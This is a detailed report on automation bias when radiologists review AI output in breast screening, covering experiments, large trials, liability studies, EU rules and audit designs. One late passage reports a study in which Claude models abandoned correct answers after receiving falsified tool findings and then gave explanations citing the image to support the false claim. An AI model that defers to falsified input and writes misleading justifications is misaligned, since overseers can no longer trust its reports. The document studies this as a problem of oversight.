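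Researchers at Warwick tested more direct warnings in three experiments, each with 40 untrained participants. In the first, half the participants read that prompts greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that prompts were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning had no measurable effect.

The second experiment used stronger versions of both messages. One group read that the prompts had been accurate and that readers should use them. The other read that the prompts were often wrong, followed by "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The warned group missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place and had fewer false alarms when a healthy breast had a prompt. They did not miss significantly more of the correctly prompted cancers. Their *d′* was also higher when prompts were wrong, so they were better at telling cancer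 from healthy tissue, not just more reluctant to report it.

Half of the mammograms in that experiment showed cancer. When the researchers lowered the share to 10% in the third experiment, which is still higher than in real screening, the strong warning reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. The unwarned group had also read an instruction to use the prompts, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. It would also be impractical for a hospital to buy software and then order its radiologists to ignore it.

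More information about the software can even impair decisions. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) found this in an experiment in which people judged mammograms, reported in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. The experiment had more than 600 participants, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, so few if any can have been specialists.

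Nobody seems to have properly tested whether knowing an AI's error rate protects radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues told all their radiologists how accurate the AI was, so the study had no uninformed group for comparison.

### Records and juries

Thomas Dratsch, who led the Cologne experiment, told RSNA that automation bias may decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. Recording the radiologist's first impression might encourage that sense of accountability. Recording the AI's output could have the opposite effect, because the record would later show that the radiologist had overruled the software. In Rhode Island, Bernstein and colleagues found only small differences between sessions in which the AI result stayed on file, came with a box or was deleted afterwards.

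Radiologists have some reason to worry about such records. In a later experiment, Bernstein and his colleagues asked American adults to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The participants were "only everyday people", as he put it in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), because such people would sit on a real jury. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, puts their number at 1,334 and gives these shares who held the radiologist liable:

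| AI result | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI detected it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Knowing the AI's error rate made the jurors more lenient. When they learned that half of the AI's positive results were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for dismissing a correct alert about the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who blamed the radiologist from half to a third.

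A product like the aneurysm software in Munich, which is used on mostly healthy people, would produce a much higher share of false alarms. Jurors who knew that might be even more forgiving, although the experiment tested only the 50% rate.

Without such information, the jurors' judgements give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI whether it raises an alert or reports "normal". Jurors assign the most blame for dismissing a correct alert, so it is legally safest to order tests even for alerts that look false. They assign less blame for agreeing with a wrong "normal", so radiologists have less legal reason to question one. How far radiologists respond to this pressure is unclear, because the jury experiment measured only what jurors thought.

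Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output seems to reduce blame as well. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, in what Penn State describes as the same case the team had used before. The radiologist made the same mistake in two versions of the case, but read the scan once with the AI's feedback in one version, and both before and after seeing the AI's output in the other. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two.

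The evidence that reading first protects a radiologist in court is therefore better than the evidence that it protects patients. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls reading first a trade-off between legal risk and reading time that each practice must settle for itself. Radiologists might treat the first reading as a formality and glance at the scan just to have it on record, in which case jurors' verdicts might be too lenient.

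### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by how well experiments with radiologists support them. The evidence is weak even for those ranked highest, and Conti notes that direct evidence about cognitive biases in breast imaging with AI is limited.

| Safeguard | Evidence from radiologists | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Heatmaps | Errors halved in Milan, but in a session that always came last; no significant effect among 92 radiologists elsewhere | No clear increase in reading time; may make wrong advice more convincing |
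| 2. Marks only on request | Slightly more recalls of low-scoring cancers in Nijmegen than with everything on display; could be chance | Readers who don't ask lose the benefit of correct marks |
| 3. Reading first | Almost no difference in Milan | A second look at every scan; readers may reject more good advice |
| 4. General warnings | No significant effect from videos | A few minutes; stronger warnings could lead readers to neglect good advice |
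| 5. Records | Slightly more false alarms in Rhode Island when the AI's result stayed on file; no test of recording first impressions | Time to write them; possibly more unnecessary tests |
| 6. Telling readers the error rate | No comparison with uninformed radiologists | Little time; could worsen decisions, as greater transparency did at Warwick |

Heatmaps rank first because they are the only safeguard shown to produce a large, statistically significant reduction in radiologists' errors. A single experiment that randomized the order of sessions and used mistakes the AI actually made could overturn this ranking. The Milan researchers also recommend training radiologists on common AI mistakes and on cases where AI and radiologists disagree. This might work better than a general warning because radiologists would know what to look for, but none of these experiments tested it.

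Showing marks on request may be the better choice for cancers that the software fails to mark, although the advantage in Nijmegen could be chance. Radiologists can still benefit from the software under this arrangement. In the first Nijmegen experiment, they also had to click to see the marks, and they were more accurate with AI than without it.

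## How the effect appears in working clinics

In the Nottingham experiment, nearly one mammogram in four showed a cancer that the AI had missed. Such cancers are much rarer in routine screening. If 4 women in every 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, then one mammogram in 2,500 shows a cancer that the AI missed. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about two such cancers in that time.

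One in ten is a round figure for the share of cancers that AI misses, and the true share depends on which cancers are counted. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI on past mammograms from about 45,600 women in London, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI did not mark about 6% of the cancers that screening had caught at the time and 72% of those found later. Many of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original mammograms.

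An overall gain in sensitivity can hide a large loss on the cancers that AI misses. The table illustrates this for 100,000 women, using the Nottingham readers' sensitivity on those cancers (71% alone, 39% with AI) and an assumed rise from 80% to 85% with AI on all other cancers.

| Cancers among 100,000 women | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 360 that the AI marks | 288 | 306 |
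| 40 that the AI misses | 28 | 16 |
| All 400 | 316 | 322 |

The programme would find six more cancers and could fairly report that AI had helped, but its readers would miss 12 of the 28 unmarked cancers that they would have caught alone. The Nottingham rates may not hold in a clinic, because readers behave differently when cancer is rare.

### How rarity changes what readers do

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe measured how the rarity of cancer affects mammogram readers. They slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a screening clinic's regular workload, and readers missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms as a test set, they missed 12%.

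One reason is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they report something, which is partly rational. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. In a test set where half the women have cancer, a woman with that shadow has a 91% chance of having cancer. In screening, where 4 in 1,000 women have cancer, the chance is about 4%.

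Automation bias could be stronger when cancer is rare, because radiologists have few chances to notice the AI's failures. In a study of 26,693 screening mammograms that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes, the AI's negative results were right 99.8% to 99.9% of the time. This is a weaker reason to trust them than it seems, because software that called every woman healthy would be right 99.6% of the time if 4 in 1,000 had cancer. A radiologist can hardly tell the AI from such software through daily experience.

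But the rarity of cancer could also limit the harm from automation bias. If readers in a clinic already miss more of the difficult cancers because cancer is rare, a missing mark can overturn fewer correct decisions. A mark might even help readers catch some of the cancers they would otherwise miss. Google's AI marked about 7% of the healthy women in Warren and colleagues' study. With 4 cancers per 1,000 women, a mark would raise the chance of cancer from 0.4% to about 5%, which gives the reader a reason to look harder. However, about 19 in 20 marks would be false, and a reader who dismisses false marks all day may start to dismiss correct ones too.

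### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

American radiologists used CAD widely before anyone knew whether it worked in practice. The Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, soon began paying extra for it. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* puts the cost at more than $400 million a year.

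Two large studies then found no clear benefit from CAD. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Constance Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

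| Measure | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The only statistically significant change in the table is the fall in specificity in Fenton, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies also rose by about a fifth. Radiologists would produce this pattern if they followed false prompts, but also if they had become more cautious for some other reason. In addition, only seven facilities adopted the software.

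In Lehman's most worrying result, 107 radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and others without it, and their odds of catching a cancer were 47% lower with CAD. If they caught 87% of cancers without it, they would catch about 78% with it. A loss of that size would fit the London experiments, in which readers seemed to take a missing prompt as reassurance. However, the confidence interval ran from 3% to 71% lower, and the mammograms were not randomly assigned, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

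Automation bias probably contributed to these disappointing results, but nobody can say how much, because both studies compared totals and did not link each missed cancer to the marks on the screen. CAD may simply have been a poor product. Warren and colleagues cite a British screening study in which it placed 1.59 false marks per case, so correct marks were easy to miss. Many of the correct marks would also have pointed to cancers the radiologist had already seen. If radiologists had ignored such software completely, their averages would have been much the same as Lehman's. Gains on marked cancers may also have cancelled out losses on unmarked ones, as Alberdi and colleagues found in the British trial.

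### More cancers found, with little known about those missed

Google's AI placed 0.12 false marks per case, less than a tenth as many as the older software. Screening programmes use modern AI in different ways, but they generally report finding more cancers with it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

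In the German study PRAIM, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares examinations read with and without AI, after a statistical adjustment for that choice. In GEMINI, the AI checked examinations in Aberdeen after two people had read them without it (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). ASSURE compared American clinics before and after they adopted AI (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*).

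| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 29% more with AI | Specificity 98.5% with and without AI | Interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 |
| PRAIM | 5.7 without AI, 6.7 with it | 38.3 per 1,000 without AI, 37.4 with it | Not yet known |
| GEMINI (partly simulated) | 9.7 without AI, 10.7 with it | 0.8% fewer with AI | Not yet known |
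| ASSURE | 4.6 without AI, 5.6 with it | 106 per 1,000 without AI, 111 with it | No data |

The 29% figure comes from ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). MASAI is the only one of the four with results on missed cancers, and its results are reassuring about the system as a whole. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Invasive interval cancers fell from 89 to 75.

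Automation bias could still cause some harm that a trial of this size would not detect. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and the confidence interval runs from 33 fewer to 17 more with AI. At the Nottingham rates, radiologists would miss six or seven cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group because the AI had not marked them, too few to detect in the total.

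To look for that harm, researchers could run the same AI on the control group's mammograms, then compare how many low-scoring cancers readers caught in each group. They still could not attribute the whole difference to misled readers, because a low score in MASAI also meant that one person read the examination instead of two, and a second reader might have caught a cancer that the first missed.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes another trial, designed by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, in which no radiologist read the low-risk examinations. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI alone cleared about two-thirds of the examinations, and that the programme found 15% more cancers with nearly 15% more recalls. This design prevents a low score from misleading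 a radiologist on the low-risk examinations, but it also leaves no radiologist to correct the score if it is wrong.

*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a much larger trial, now under way in Britain, will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader. At a rate of 0.4 AI-missed cancers per 1,000 women, the trial would include about 280 such cancers, compared with 14 in Nottingham. That might be enough to measure what readers do when the AI misses a cancer, provided the researchers record what each reader saw and decided.

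### General radiologists with a specialist behind them

*Closing the Performance Gap between Generalists and Breast Imaging Specialists* (Matthew McCabe and colleagues, *Radiology*, 21 July 2026) used the ASSURE rollout to compare general radiologists with breast specialists. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms, according to the DeepHealth press release *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026). DeepHealth makes the software and employs McCabe.

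*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that 60 general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, up from 3.76 without it. The 35 specialists found 4.76 with AI, which was not a significant change. The general radiologists also recalled more women with AI, 10.4%, up from 9.06%, but a larger share of those they recalled had cancer. The general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists 11, so years in practice were a poor predictor of how many cancers a reader would find without AI.

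Some of the improvement among general radiologists may have come from the breast specialists who checked their cases, so the AI did not necessarily make them better readers. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious, a specialist also reviewed it. A specialist who agreed with the AI discussed the case with the first radiologist, who made the final decision. Across ASSURE as a whole, specialists reviewed 16,763 examinations this way, or 8% of the total. Radiologists also knew about the review, which may have made them more willing to recall women in the first place. Louis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the review from the effect of the AI's marks.

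This arrangement protects women against automation neglect, because a second person examines the AI alerts that the first one dismissed. It doesn't protect them when the AI rates a cancer as low risk, because one radiologist then reads the examination with that rating on the screen and no specialist checks the reading. The study had no data on missed cancers, so detection could have improved overall while more of the cancers rated low risk were missed.

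### Cancers behind a "normal" tag

PRAIM provides the closest thing to direct evidence on false reassurance. The German software tagged more than half of all examinations "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases. It computed a result for every woman, including those whose radiologists did not use the AI viewer, so the two groups of readers can be compared on the examinations it classified as normal. The rates in the table were calculated from the published counts.

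| Examinations tagged "normal" | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 10,000 | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Readers with the AI found cancers in the tagged examinations only about half as often as readers without it. They also read these examinations quickly, in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for examinations without a tag or alert. Both findings would fit the tag having made them careless, but they recalled slightly more women, and careless readers should have recalled fewer.

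A more serious weakness of the comparison is that radiologists often read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination might have switched for the same reason, which would have moved some cancers into the right-hand column. With only 45 cancers in total, chance could also account for much of the difference.

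Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the harm would be small compared with the benefit. At the rate in the right-hand column, readers with the AI would have found 36 cancers in the tagged examinations, 16 more than they did. The researchers estimate, after adjustment, an overall gain of one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, or about 260 in the AI group.

### AI alerts that readers dismissed

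Evidence that radiologists reject AI suggestions is easier to find, because clinics can count rejected alerts. In PRAIM, radiologists first read each examination without AI marks. If they cleared one that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed them the location. They rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts, slightly more than half. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The PRAIM researchers write that those cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be too strong, since the second radiologist could have caught some of them. The researchers don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

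In Aberdeen, readers dismissed nearly all the alerts. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom two readers had cleared, and a further review led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers. Almost two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. This speed may have been reasonable, since most of the alerts were probably false and the short reviews still led to three of the 11 cancers being found. Reviewers explained about half of their dismissals by saying that the breast had not changed noticeably since the previous mammogram.

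A low recall rate after AI alerts does not by itself prove that radiologists neglected the alerts. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system assessed each of 54,991 women, and anyone flagged by at least one of the three went to a consensus discussion. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last is calculated from them.

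| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

In the discussion, radiologists recalled women flagged by the AI alone only a third as often as those flagged by one radiologist, yet found twice as many cancers per flag. They may have been too quick to dismiss the AI's flags, or they may have recalled the few women whose images looked alarming and correctly cleared the rest. The answer depends on how many of the women they cleared had cancer, which the researchers planned to find out through later follow-up.

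The cases that both radiologists flagged and the AI did not are evidence against deference. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports 629 women in this group. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 360 of them, including about nine with cancer that the AI had missed and about 350 who were false alarms.

Warren and colleagues already knew which women later developed cancer, so they could check whether readers were right to overrule the AI. They simulated a clinic in which the AI replaced the second reader, and asked 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, to settle the cases that needed arbitration. The pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, but also 93 of its correct recalls. The table, calculated from the published rates, covers women recalled by the AI, the first reader or both.

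| Women | Recalled before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration | Share of recalls kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer caught by the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 93% |
| Cancer found later | 33.4% | 8.4% | 25% |
| No cancer | 11.8% | 3.2% | 27% |

The pairs upheld recalls for women whose cancer surfaced later no more often than for healthy women. Arbitration also failed to separate the two groups when two humans read the images without AI, upholding 41% of recalls in the first group and 40% in the second. The evidence in the images may have been too faint. The AI also often flagged women who had cancer without marking the cancer itself. This happened with 36 of the 84 women whose recalls were overruled and whose cancer had a known location. A reader who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot would have been right to reject the mark.

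The most likely cases of automation neglect are the 24 women whose cancer the AI had marked correctly without marking anything else. Another 20 had a correct mark along with stray ones, which may have made the correct one less convincing. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the readers could see but the AI did not analyse. In about two-thirds of those cases, readers reported that the earlier images had changed their decision. Comparing images over time is normally a strength of human readers, but here it may have led them to dismiss cancers that had not yet visibly grown.

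## Human review as a check on AI

Most clinics that use AI leave the final decision to a radiologist, assuming that a skilled person who sees the AI's output will catch its errors. This protects patients less when the radiologist and the AI often fail on the same cases.

### The chance that both miss a cancer

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses, given that the AI missed)

Of the cancers the AI missed in the Nottingham experiment, the median reader missed 29% when working alone and 61% with the AI's output on the screen.

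- **The human reads independently:** 10% × 29% = 2.9% of all cancers
- **The human sees the AI's output:** 10% × 61% = 6.1% of all cancers

Human review reduces missed cancers whether or not the reader sees the AI's output, since the AI alone would miss 10%. But showing the reader the output roughly doubles the share of cancers that both miss, from 2.9%. To get back to 2.9% while still showing the output, a hospital would need an AI that missed only 4.8% of cancers, and readers who did not become even less careful when using the better AI.

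A hospital that used the reader's general miss rate would think its safeguard was even better. Radiologists in the first Nijmegen experiment missed about 18% of all cancers without AI, which would give 10% × 18% = 1.8%. This calculation is wrong because it assumes that the AI's errors and the radiologist's are independent. Both tend to miss the same faint cancers, and hiding the AI's output does not make those easier to see.

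The table repeats the calculation for the three experiments that tested readers on cancers without a correct mark. Each calculation assumes that the AI misses 10% of cancers.

| Experiment | Both miss, human reads alone | Both miss, human sees the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nottingham | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| London (visible cancers with no marks) | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Nijmegen, second experiment (all output displayed) | 7.3% | 8.8% |

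The increases may not be due entirely to the AI. The Nottingham readers always used the AI in the second round, the London figures compare different readers, and the Nijmegen difference could be chance. The figures in the first column also vary a lot, because the Nijmegen radiologists missed almost three-quarters of these cancers without AI. As AI improves, the cancers it still misses will probably be the hardest ones, so human reviewers may catch fewer of them even when they read without the AI.

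The formula leaves out cancers that the AI catches and the human dismisses. In the first Nijmegen experiment, radiologists dismissed 4.4% of the AI's correct highest-risk ratings. If they dismissed 4.4% of all the cancers that the AI caught, another 3.9% of cancers would go undetected. Together with the 6.1% that both miss, that makes 10%, the same share that the AI would miss by itself. This calculation combines results from two experiments, so it only illustrates how a reviewer could fail to improve cancer detection. The reviewer would still be useful for clearing the many healthy women whom the AI flags.

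### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A company must supply its system in a way that enables reviewers to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

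These requirements do not yet apply to radiology software. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most diagnostic imaging AI counts as high-risk because an outside body must assess it under the EU's medical device rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in regulated products. The original date was a year earlier, but the EU postponed it in an amending law that, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on 27 July 2026.

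In its present form, Article 14 of the EU AI Act may never apply to radiology AI. According to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, the Commission has proposed exempting medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to reinstate some of them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote in December on simplifying the device rules.

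Even if Article 14 does apply, it may not change much. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on the companies supplying AI neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A manufacturer can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour and whether the AI's output appears first. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires in most cases that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medical scans.

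In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies argue that people are more likely to notice when an AI's output is inappropriate because they understand the clinical context. The societies also warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the AI properly. A shortage of radiologists is one of the main reasons to buy AI, so human review may be weakest in the hospitals that rely most on AI. The societies call for training in the limits of AI and for continued monitoring after a hospital introduces it.

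The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts of research on general-purpose AI, calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses. It also lists automation bias and the limited speed of human decisions as weaknesses of such oversight. It makes no policy recommendations.

### Whether awareness helps

There is no good evidence that radiologists catch more AI errors after being warned about automation bias. Video warnings had no measurable effect on radiologists, and stronger warnings had mixed results among untrained people. According to TechTarget, the Cologne researchers suggested teaching users how the AI reasons and displaying a confidence level with each result, but their experiment tested neither idea.

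Checking an AI's suggestions takes effort even for reviewers who know about automation bias. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. For a radiologist, the extra effort would mean fully searching every mammogram the AI left unmarked, although almost all of them are normal.

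Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested an instruction to check the AI's findings against the image, which is more specific than a general warning. The reviewers were four Claude AI models instead of people. They answered yes-or-no questions about medical images, then received a false finding from an image-analysis tool and answered again. The model that deferred most abandoned 15 of its 18 correct answers without the instruction and 9 with it. Two others also deferred less with the instruction, while the fourth abandoned one of its 13 correct answers either way. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and people may respond differently.

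The models' written explanations were poor evidence of independent checking. One model first described a patient's diaphragm as normally domed. After receiving a false claim attributed to a radiologist, it described the dome as gone and cited the image as evidence. If human reviewers do something similar, a hospital could not tell from their written reports whether they had deferred to the AI. No one seems to have tested this with radiologists.

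### Ways to arrange the work

The smallest change would be to keep the radiologist as reviewer but require them to read the scan before seeing the AI's output. The radiologist would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital could see afterwards which decisions had changed. But reading first made almost no difference in Milan, and a radiologist who has recorded a suspicion can still drop it when the AI marks nothing. A stricter rule could prevent this by sending every suspicion from the first reading to a colleague, whatever the AI found. More healthy women would then need a second opinion, and radiologists might start recording fewer suspicions to avoid the extra work.

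Alternatively, the human and the AI can read independently, and someone can compare the results. This removes the AI's influence on the first decision, so with the Nottingham figures both would miss 2.9% of cancers. The drawback is that they would often disagree. In the study by Warren and colleagues, Google's AI marked about 7% of healthy women. If a radiologist recalled 3% of them and the two sets of false alarms were unrelated, the AI and the radiologist would disagree about roughly 950 of every 10,000 women screened, nearly all of them healthy.

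The reviewers who settle those disagreements usually know what the AI concluded, so it can influence the decision again at that stage. They may also dismiss the AI too readily, as some seem to have done in Warren and colleagues' simulation. The 2.9% therefore applies only if the reviewers uphold every correct suspicion.

A hospital could also divide the cases, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for chest X-rays, with the AI deciding some alone and radiologists reading the rest without its predictions. Radiologists can't defer to output they never see, and they have fewer scans to read. But no one catches the AI's mistakes in the cases it decides alone. If a share *s* of the cancers that the AI misses are in that group, the share of all cancers missed through AI errors is:

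10% × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 29%]

When *s* is 45%, the result is 6.1%, the same as when a radiologist sees the AI's output on every case. If *s* is higher, dividing the cases leads to more of these cancers being missed than ordinary review does. The value could easily be that high, because the AI tends to give low scores to the cancers it misses, and a hospital would leave low-scoring examinations to the AI. Dividing the cases this way can still increase the total number of cancers found, as it did in Elías-Cabot and colleagues' trial.

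Even with the easy cases removed, cancer would still be rare among the rest, and therefore easy to miss. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe's calculation that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half the cases, all of them cancer-free, raises the share to only 0.8%. Radiologists might become more alert if they believed the remaining cases were much riskier than they are, but Wolfe treats this as an open question.

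Hospitals could add regular audits to any of these arrangements. Clauser proposes regular tests that would measure how often a hospital's AI misses a cancer, but not how often the radiologist then misses it too. To measure that, a hospital could plant known AI errors in the normal workload. Bengio and colleagues mention similar "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether staff depend too much on AI.

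Such a test would need only about 100 readings of planted cancers to estimate the miss rate of a hospital's readers to within roughly 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell 29% from 61%. Ten radiologists could provide those readings by reading ten planted mammograms each, although a larger variety of cancers would make the result less dependent on a few images.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's experiment showed that planting test cases in a working clinic is practical. A hospital auditing its readers this way would have to use old cases with a known diagnosis, since falsifying the AI's output for a current patient could delay treatment. Planted cancers would make cancer more common among the cases, and readers who expected tests might search more carefully than usual. The audit would then underestimate the normal miss rate, but the extra care would benefit patients.

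Independent reading seems the best choice for programmes that already pay for two readings of each scan, because it removes the AI's influence from the first decision without leaving any scan to the AI alone. For a radiologist who works alone, reading the scan before seeing the AI's suggestion is easier to introduce, but the evidence that it protects patients is weak. Hospitals should use planted errors whichever arrangement they choose, because without them they can only guess how many of the AI's mistakes their radiologists catch.

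### Beyond radiology

The Nottingham readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers without help but only 39% when they saw the AI's output, so they failed to use an ability they had. In any field, an organisation that relies on people to check an AI needs to test them with the AI's output in front of them, because people who do a task well alone may not be good at checking an AI's work on it.

According to AuntMinnieEurope, the Milan researchers argue that any AI system that issues a recommendation, risk score, heatmap or priority signal may influence human judgement in ways that standard accuracy measures do not capture. This is plausible, since psychologists found the same bias in aviation, but the size of the effect in mammography does not predict its size elsewhere. A screening radiologist usually spends less than a minute on a few still images and may wait months or years to learn of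 a missed cancer. Someone checking a computer program can run and test it, and often see quickly whether it works, which could make errors easier to catch if the reviewer takes the time.

Some reviewers could not judge the AI's work even without its influence, such as a manager approving software in a programming language he or she can't read, or a scientist checking an AI's argument in an unfamiliar field. They are probably in a weaker position than expert radiologists. They might miss nearly all of the AI's errors from the start, so hiding the AI's answer or asking for an independent judgement first would achieve little. The radiology experiments did not test this. The closest was the second Nijmegen experiment, in which radiologists working alone recalled only about a quarter of the low-scoring cancers, but they were still experts looking at a familiar kind of image.

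Skilled reviewers could also move towards that weaker position over time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. One study over a few months is not enough to show a lasting loss of skill. But the radiologists in most of these experiments learned to read scans before AI was common, and those who train with it from the beginning may develop less unaided skill. If so, an independent first reading would protect patients less, although doing one regularly might help radiologists keep the skill.
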